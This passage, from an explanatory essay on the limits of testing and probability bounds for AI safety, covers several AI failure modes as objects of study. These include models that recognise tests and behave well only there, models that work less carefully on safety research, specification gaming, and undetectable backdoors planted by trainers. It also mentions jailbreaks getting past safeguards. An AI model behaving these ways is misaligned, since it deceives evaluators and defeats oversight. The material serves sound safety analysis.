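But the same study also found assumptions that had not been made explicit. The developers of Verdi, one of the systems, assumed that a single operation would always read a complete request from the network, and noticed this assumption only when a partial request crashed the server. A formal model lists the assumptions that its developers thought of or that the proof forced them to write down, but others remain in the surrounding code and in the choice of what to model. Part of Kobeissi's complaint is that users of verified libraries could not easily tell what the proofs covered.

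Supporters also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read, and it could be much narrower than the one a verifier needs. To cause a catastrophe, an AI only has to predict the results of one plan that works, but the verifier's model has to represent the danger in every plan the AI might propose.

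All strategies rest on assumptions, but they differ in how likely those assumptions are to fail and in what happens if they do. A developer who keeps a dangerous AI away from laboratories and power grids makes assumptions about locks, networks and staff. A developer who connects the AI to those systems behind a verifier makes similar assumptions about the verifier's security, and must also assume that the world model and the specification leave out nothing important. The second developer may gain far more from the AI but needs a reason to believe the extra assumptions, which writing them down doesn't provide.

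## How much evidence a very small failure probability requires

Tests can provide some of that reason, because they run the real system, including whatever its designers forgot to put in the model. But claiming a smaller probability of failure requires more tests, and the probability of a catastrophe has to be very small.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of a clean record is again (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take surprising luck, so statisticians reject any p that gives such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

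$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*: n failure-free trials support the claim that p is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The million failure-free miles in the earlier road test therefore support a limit of three failures per million miles. The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, it is not the probability that the limit is correct.

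For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), which is 13.8 when δ is one in a million. Reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million therefore takes less than five times as many trials, but each tenfold reduction in the bound on the failure probability takes ten times as many.

Regulators chose aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as a matter of policy. Demonstrating that a system meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running in parallel. If one failure occurs during testing, the total required rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

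Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a computer with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, about the most that budgets allow, the average would be 114,000 years.

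Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next year. Its chance of failing in the next year would fall to one in a million only after about a million years without a failure.

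The main obstacle to testing is the number of inputs a system must handle, and some systems handle few. Butler and Finelli suppose that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input once a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. Tests can therefore support strong claims about an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act.

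Language models also answer test questions quickly, so a developer with enough computing power and a way to judge the answers could collect three billion without a failure and claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per answer. But deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, so this limit would still allow one or more failures a day. If even one failure is unacceptable, the limit has to apply to the probability of any failure during the whole deployment. Showing that this probability is below one in a million takes about three million times as many failure-free answers as the deployment will produce.

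### Repairs and spare versions

Developers usually repair the faults that tests reveal, so the final program should be more reliable than its test record suggests. *Reliability-growth models* are meant to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to the failure rates at successive stages of repair and extending it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages, and on the fitted line it falls by a factor of about four with each repair. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second would need a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, the time to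 find the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures hold only if the line stays straight far below any observed failure rate.

Another approach, called *N-version programming*, is to have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on a given input with probability p, and they fail independently, the system fails with probability about 3p². For p = 10⁻⁶ and one input per second, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, using programs whose individual failure probabilities are high enough to measure by testing. Without independence, they can only say that the system's failure probability per hour is between 0 and about 1 per cent.

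Tests also can't establish that versions fail independently when joint failures are supposed to be extremely rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about 3 times in 10¹⁰ hours. If they really fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure, even though joint failures are about 300 times more frequent than calculated. Experiments can still refute independence when joint failures are common enough to observe.

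### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment refuted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

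Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

One pair of programs shows how little protection a second version may add. In a million tests, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on those same 323 and 613 others. Multiplying the two failure rates predicts 0.3 joint failures, about a thousandth of the actual number.

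The programmers had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the task. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment covered a single small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accept that several versions may still be safer than one, and reject only the reliability figures calculated by assuming that versions fail independently. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed its conclusion. Language models have now made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with such versions.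 If the same model writes every version, its misconceptions may appear in all of them.

### Multiplying the safeguards of an AI

AI developers also rely on several layers of protection. A model may refuse dangerous requests, one filter may check what users ask, and another may check what the model answers. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail assumes that the layers fail independently.

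Suppose that 99 per cent of dangerous requests are ordinary, and that each of the three safeguards misses one in a thousand of these. The other 1 per cent are in an unusual format, and each safeguard misses half of them. Each safeguard then misses about 0.6 per cent of all dangerous requests, and multiplying the three rates gives 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the true probability that a request gets past all three is

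$$0.99 \times 0.001^3 + 0.01 \times 0.5^3 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{-3}$$

This is almost 6,000 times higher, even though the safeguards make their mistakes independently within each format. They have difficulty with the same requests, as the students' programs did. Safeguards may have even more in common if developers build them from similar networks and train them on similar examples of misuse. Someone searching for failures will also concentrate on the unusual formats.

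Developers can avoid the multiplication by testing the complete system. To show that fewer than one dangerous request in ten million gets through, they would need to test it on about 30 million representative dangerous requests, and it would have to block all of them.

### What engineers know before the tests

Engineers reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A short program with a machine-checked proof deserves more trust than a long one written in a hurry, even if both have passed the same tests. But such evidence is hard to turn into a prior for the failure probability. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that experts can supply a full prior distribution, because they see few comparable programs and rarely learn a program's true failure rate.

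*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor, who states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic prediction. One such belief is the probability that a program is perfect, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define as never failing in a specific operating environment. Engineers may be able to justify a probability of perfection if the program is simple enough, though tests can never prove that it is perfect.

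Let P be the prior probability of perfection, and suppose that an imperfect program fails each demand with probability q. After t demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another s is

$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{t+s}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{t}}$$

The value of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction lies between 0 and 1. If imperfect programs always failed (q = 1), a single success would prove that this one was perfect. If q were almost 0, an imperfect program would hardly ever fail. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a more complicated prior with the same P cannot give a lower R than this worst value of q does.

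For example, suppose P is 0.5 and a fleet of cars has used a program for a year without a failure. In the worst case, an imperfect program would have had a 41 per cent chance of surviving that year. The program then has an 82.8 per cent chance of surviving another year of equal use, compared with the 50 per cent that Littlewood and Strigini get from a state of ignorance.

The gain is large, but 82.8 per cent is far from good enough when failure would be catastrophic. The same formula gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to keep the worst-case probability of failure during a system's lifetime below one in a million.

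| Prior probability that the program is perfect | Failure-free testing needed, in lifetimes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280,000 |
| 0.9 | 39,000 |
| 0.999 | 370 |
| 0.999996 | 1 |

A shutdown system that faces 100 demands in its lifetime could be tested for 370 lifetimes, or 37,000 demands. But the claim would then rest mainly on the 0.999, which is hard to defend given how often careful arguments fail. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing P on the record of earlier products from the same process, but acknowledge that nobody can be certain those products were perfect either.

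If one of two safeguards could plausibly be perfect, we can also multiply probabilities without assuming that the two fail on different inputs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* describes a bound obtained by multiplying the failure probability of one safeguard by the probability that the other is not perfect. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous DNA order in a thousand. Behind it is a simple verified program that compares each order with a list of approved sequences and has a 95 per cent chance of being perfect. The probability that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. A perfect program never fails, and the calculation treats an imperfect one as if it always failed, so it doesn't matter which orders are difficult. The calculation does assume that the classifier's miss rate is unrelated to whether the program is perfect.

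The method can also include the assessor's doubt about whether the tests are independent, as in Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. But cautious calculations may not make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor's log counts errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

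None of this helps much with a language model, because nobody can seriously claim that it might be perfect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the best model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

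### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Since direct sampling needs so many samples, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of behaviour that they would probably never see in a normal test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark for such methods using three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

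The more successful methods used *importance sampling*, in which testers draw inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more common, then correct for having done so. If p is the original distribution and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_p(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)\right]$$

If the sampling distribution q makes a failing input a thousand times as common, that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to extreme values, without searching for a failure. One of them splits each sampled internal state into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible way. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling overall.

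Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this benchmark and found that importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real deployment. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

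Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, the series has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a tester can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the internal states did not follow the assumed distribution. The older method that overestimated did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, as they might be by a safety regulator.

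Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, matching the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

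The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original. Suppose the original gives dangerous instructions in plain language with probability 10⁻⁶ and in computer code with probability 10⁻⁴, but the altered model almost never uses code. Most runs will then give a steady estimate near 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Their method still depends on the model's internal signals to identify those answers.

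Jones and colleagues forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. For each test query, they measure the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert this to a score ψ = −log(−log p). If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large n

$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In their main experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical model. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too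 low 34 per cent of the time.

Such forecasts can warn a developer that a model is likely to fail after release, but they are much weaker evidence that it won't. Their longest successful extrapolation covers a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from a thousand test queries to a day's use of a popular model is a millionfold increase. None of these estimates is an upper bound with a stated δ, and an estimate of zero may mean only that the search failed.

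### When tests are not a fair sample

The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can help with this, but not if people later use the model differently.

Suppose a system passes three million tests, 3,000 of which involve an unusual situation. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the overall failure probability. For the unusual situation, the bound is 10⁻³ because it rests on only 3,000 tests. If that situation later makes up a tenth of real use, the overall failure probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the original bound, even though the system hasn't changed. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to recalculate the bound when the mix of demands changes. To do this,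 testers must know which kinds of demand matter and their new proportions.

A more troubling possibility, discussed by Wu and Hilton, is a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Suppose such a model causes harm once in a thousand uses unless it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then one in a million. It would have a 74 per cent chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on its failure probability, a hundredth of the true figure. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the danger.

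Tests can also mislead when the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Suppose a model works less carefully whenever a task is described as safety research. Tests that describe the same work as ordinary programming would then underestimate the failure rate for safety researchers, even if the tasks themselves are a fair sample.

Testers who thought of comparing the two descriptions would soon notice the gap if failures were common. But if changing the description raised the probability of a catastrophic action from one in a million to two in a million, they would need more than 20 million runs under each description to have a good chance of noticing it.

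Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything that might occur in deployment. Suppose every real input is at least w times as probable in the test as in deployment. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{deployment}}(\text{failure}) \leq \frac{1}{w}\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{test}}(\text{failure})$$

This bound holds even for a model that looks for clues, because the test includes the same clues. But most of the inputs in a test this broad are ones that nobody will ever send. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ in deployment requires a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹² in the test, which is a thousandth of the probability of the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

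## Bounds against adversaries who choose the worst case

A bound based on a fair sample of normal use gives little protection against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the inputs. If f(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and D is the distribution of inputs in normal use, testing can support a bound of the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_{x \sim D}[f(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon$$

but protection against someone who can pick any input requires

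$$\max_x f(x) = 0$$

Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail. A million random queries then have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one failure, while an attacker who can work out which input causes it needs only one query. Partial knowledge also helps the attacker, who may know only that all the failures belong to a rare type that makes up one in 10,000 normal inputs. One in 100 inputs of that type then causes a failure, so random guesses within the type will succeed after about 100 attempts on average.

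The earlier inequality for tests that don't match deployment also applies to attackers. If the probability of failure in normal use is at most ε, and an attacker makes no input more than k times as probable as in normal use, the probability of failure under attack is at most kε. In the example, k is 10,000, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100. If the attacker sends a single chosen input x, k is 1/D(x), where D(x) is the probability of x in normal use, and this may be so large that the bound exceeds 1. An average bound rules out failure on every input only if ε is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. For a program that reads 64 random bits, ε would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

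*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the program's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the sample will probably miss wrong decisions on rare applications, and a dishonest company could have trained the program to make those errors on purpose.

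### Attackers, reacting environments and the AI itself

An outside attacker wants the system to fail and can keep trying. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Capable attacks have also become cheap. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, although the safeguards were off, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

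A bound can also fail when nobody is hostile, because people adjust to a new system for their own reasons. Suppose a self-driving car fails 50 times per million miles when other drivers cut in closely, and 0.5 times per million miles otherwise. If drivers cut in on 1 per cent of miles, the overall rate is about one failure per million. Once they learn that the car always gives way, they may cut in on 5 per cent of miles, which would triple the rate. The lowest limit that holds however drivers react is 50 per million. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers of powerful AI to assume that such changes will happen, because using the AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

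An AI becomes an adversary when it searches for plans that score well and the score is imperfect. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases where this happened without any intention to cheat. A program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled repeatedly to hit the same bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

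A risk estimator can fail in the same way. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans an AI could propose is a dangerous plan that the guardrail mistakenly approves. A test of the guardrail on random plans would then show an error rate of 0.001 per cent. Suppose also that the AI generates a million plans at random, drops those the guardrail rejects, and carries out the most profitable one left. About ten of the million will be dangerous plans that the guardrail approved. If dangerous plans are also the most profitable, as in the exploding bandit, the AI will carry out one of these ten with a probability above 99.99 per cent.

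This danger is harder to test for because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an adversary that arises from a system's own optimisation appears only once the optimisation is powerful enough. In the example, an AI that generated only 100 plans would pick a mistake about once in 1,000 decisions, so a developer who tested that weaker version might see nothing wrong.

### Cryptography

Probabilities are still useful against an adversary if they describe something the adversary doesn't control. The general form of such a bound is

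$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr(\text{failure} \mid a) \leq \varepsilon$$

where 𝒜 contains every strategy that the *threat model*, the description of what an adversary can do, allows. Cryptographers have used bounds of this kind for decades. A typical one covers every attacker a whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key length λ:

$$\Pr[a \text{ breaks the scheme}] \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

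Here negl(λ) is a negligible function, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λⁿ for every positive integer n. The probability comes from the defender's random choice of key and any random choices the attacker makes. The attacker chooses the method and may know everything about the scheme except the key. For example, an attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a year has about a 9 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of finding a particular 128-bit key.

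The bound still holds when the attacker changes because the defender creates the randomness and keeps it secret. A key chosen by fair coin tosses is equally hard to guess for everyone who hasn't seen it. The frequency of strange loan applications, by contrast, may change as soon as a fraudster arrives.

That example covers only guessing. To cover every method, cryptographers usually prove that an efficient attack would also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so a mathematician or an AI that found a fast solution could invalidate the bound for every user of the scheme at once. The threat model, and therefore negl(λ), also leaves out the more ordinary ways for a secure scheme to fail, such as stolen keys, faulty random number generators and employees who give the key away.

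### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can use the same mathematics to hide a *backdoor* from the people who test a model. A backdoor lets anyone with its secret key obtain whatever output they want by altering any input very slightly. In the bank's case, the trainer could sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval.

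"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, any classifier can be given a backdoor such that a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Second, for particular methods of training simple models, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, even a tester who has the complete model and all the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. In this second case, the trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses.

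In symbols, let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test T,

$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where T outputs 1 if it judges the model to be clean. The probabilities come from the random numbers used in training and in the test.

The bank's bound on the average error would be correct, because the backdoored model is almost exactly as accurate on ordinary applications as one without the backdoor. But for every application there is a very similar one that gets the wrong decision, so the model's worst-case error is far higher than its average error.

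The result is also an obstacle to worst-case guarantees. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoored version of the method produces classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from them. An efficient checker that never certifies a vulnerable model must reject the backdoored classifiers. It must then reject almost all the robust ones too, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The checker would therefore rarely be able to show that a model is robust, even when it is.

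These theorems show that a customer can't rely on inspecting a finished model from an untrusted trainer. They don't imply that models in use today contain backdoors, and the stronger result covers much simpler models than a chatbot. Rather than inspect the model, a customer can demand proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, but the proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. This works only when the trainer supplies nothing but computing power, because a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the method has no agreed procedure to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some backdoors survive further training by the customer.

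Their other suggestion is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, so that the noise masks small alterations. A trainer who knows the noise in advance can plan for it, and the customer has to know how large the alterations can be. If the customer does know, however, noise can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

### Noise that certifies a neighbourhood

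Image classifiers are notoriously easy to mislead with changes too small for people to see. *Randomised smoothing* builds a more stable classifier g out of any existing one, f. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets f classify each copy, and returns the most frequent answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + z) = c], \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise z changes every pixel by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most frequent answer with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change to the image smaller than R can then alter g's answer, where

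$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction p of the probability below it.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could move one pixel through its whole range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The proof is based on the classifier that does worst after the image changes, among all those that give the top answer on 99 per cent of noisy copies of the original. After a change of size 1, even that classifier gives the same answer on 63 per cent of noisy copies, so the majority answer stays the same. At a distance of 1.16, it gives that answer on only 50 per cent. Beyond that, some classifier consistent with the measurements would change its answer, so p_A and p_B alone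 can't justify a larger radius.

The attacker chooses the change and may know f, σ and the image. The defender supplies the noise. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a probability α of at most 0.001 that the resulting certificate is false. If all n copies receive the same answer, a calculation like the rule of three gives

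$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$$

For 100,000 copies this is about 3.8σ. A million copies would extend it only to 4.3σ.

An attacker can't push the chance of a false certificate above α by choosing a particular image, because the noise is drawn afresh each time. But an attacker can submit many images. If α is 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 images could be as high as 63 per cent. Lowering α to one in a billion greatly reduces this risk and only shrinks the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, with the same 100,000 copies.

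Some networks need no α because their design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, which gives every image a worst-case guarantee within a calculable distance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such a network with two billion parameters. It classified 41 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and could guarantee the correct answer against any change of size 1 for 22.4 per cent. Smoothing had already reached about 37 per cent at that distance in 2019. Since α can be one in a billion with little drawback, insisting on certainty here seems to give up a lot of protection to remove a very small risk.

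A more serious limitation of both methods is that their threat model includes so little. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than R. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but the pixel changes may add up to far more than R. A certificate also shows only that the answer will stay the same, and it may have been wrong to begin with. For a chatbot, even the definition of a small change is unclear. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have to reformulate the method for text, because language models read separate tokens and nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a token. A dangerous request in entirely new words is not a small change to a harmless one under any of these definitions.

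### Opponents who move at every step

An environment that reacts to a system does so repeatedly, and the system can respond in turn. A *Markov decision process* describes one side of this. In each state s, the system chooses an action a, and chance determines the next state s′. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the probabilities p are known only to lie in some set 𝒫(s, a), and the calculation uses the worst of them at every step. Let V(s) be the resulting probability of catastrophe from state s, with V = 1 once a catastrophe has happened and V = 0 once the danger is over. Then

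$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')$$

The minimum is the system's choice and the maximum is the environment's.

For example, a self-driving car can merge now or wait. If it merges, the probability of a crash is between 1 and 10 in 100,000, depending on how other drivers react. If it waits, the probability is between 3 and 4 in 100,000. Given how drivers have reacted in the past, the risk of merging was 2 in 100,000, so a car that relies on this record will merge. A car that follows the robust calculation will wait, and its risk will be at most 4 in 100,000 as long as the ranges are right.

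A *stochastic game* has an opponent with a list of moves b. If both sides move at the same time, the defender may do better by acting at random, so the minimum is over x, the probabilities with which the defender chooses each action:

$$V(s) = \min_x \max_b \sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a, b)\,V(s')$$

Suppose a laboratory has two entrances, and a guard can watch only one each night. The guard catches any intruder who uses the watched entrance. An intruder who uses the unwatched one has a 2 per cent chance of getting through the locks and causing a catastrophe if it is entrance A, and a 1 per cent chance if it is entrance B. In the past, 90 per cent of intruders have used A. If that pattern continued, a guard who always watched A would expect 0.1 per cent of attempted break-ins to end in catastrophe. But an intruder who learned of this habit would use B, and the probability would rise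 to 1 per cent.

If the guard watches A on two thirds of nights, chosen at random, the probability is 0.67 per cent whichever entrance the intruder uses. No other plan gives a lower maximum. The guard doesn't have to predict anything about the intruder, and the past preference for A no longer matters.

If an intruder who neither succeeds nor gets caught can return the next night, the guard's best plan becomes watching A on about 59 per cent of nights. This limits the total probability of a catastrophe to 1.4 per cent, however many nights the intruder keeps trying. A guard who kept to the one-night plan would face a 2 per cent risk from an intruder who always used B. The total risk stays limited under repeated attempts because each attempt may end in capture. An anonymous attacker on the internet, who risks nothing by trying again, would eventually succeed.

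Chance decides whether the locks hold and which entrance the guard watches. The intruder chooses an entrance, and may know the guard's plan but not the choice for that night. A tunnel, a bribe or a glimpse of the guard's schedule is outside the model. As with nondeterminism in general, the maximum probability of failure covers only the moves included in the model, and an intelligent opponent has reason to look for others.

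### Quantilizers

An AI that searches for high-scoring plans needs a different kind of limit, because nobody can list all the ways its score may be wrong. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, called a *quantilizer*. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

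Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q. It gives every other action a probability of 0, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action,

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

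Let C be the set of catastrophic actions. Adding up the inequality over C gives

$$Q(C) = \sum_{a \in C} Q(a) \leq \frac{1}{q} \sum_{a \in C} D(a) = \frac{D(C)}{q}$$

If a person would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10,000. An AI that always took the highest-scoring action would cause the catastrophe every time if the catastrophic action scored best. The quantilizer's bound is the earlier inequality for an attacker, with k = 1/q. The designer can choose q but can't control an attacker's k.

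The only randomness in the bound comes from the quantilizer's own draw. The bound holds wherever the catastrophic actions fall in the ranking, even at the very top, so it doesn't matter why the score is wrong. Nobody has to know which actions are catastrophic. MIRI adds that the bound also covers indirect routes, such as building an AI that maximises the score without limit. If a person would almost never respond to a task that way, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

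Carey sets this out as a contest between the designer and the worst possible hidden effects. Let U(a) be the stated score of an action and I(a) everything the designer cares about but left out. Assume that when people act, the hidden effects cost at most k on average. The designer then looks for the strategy S that solves

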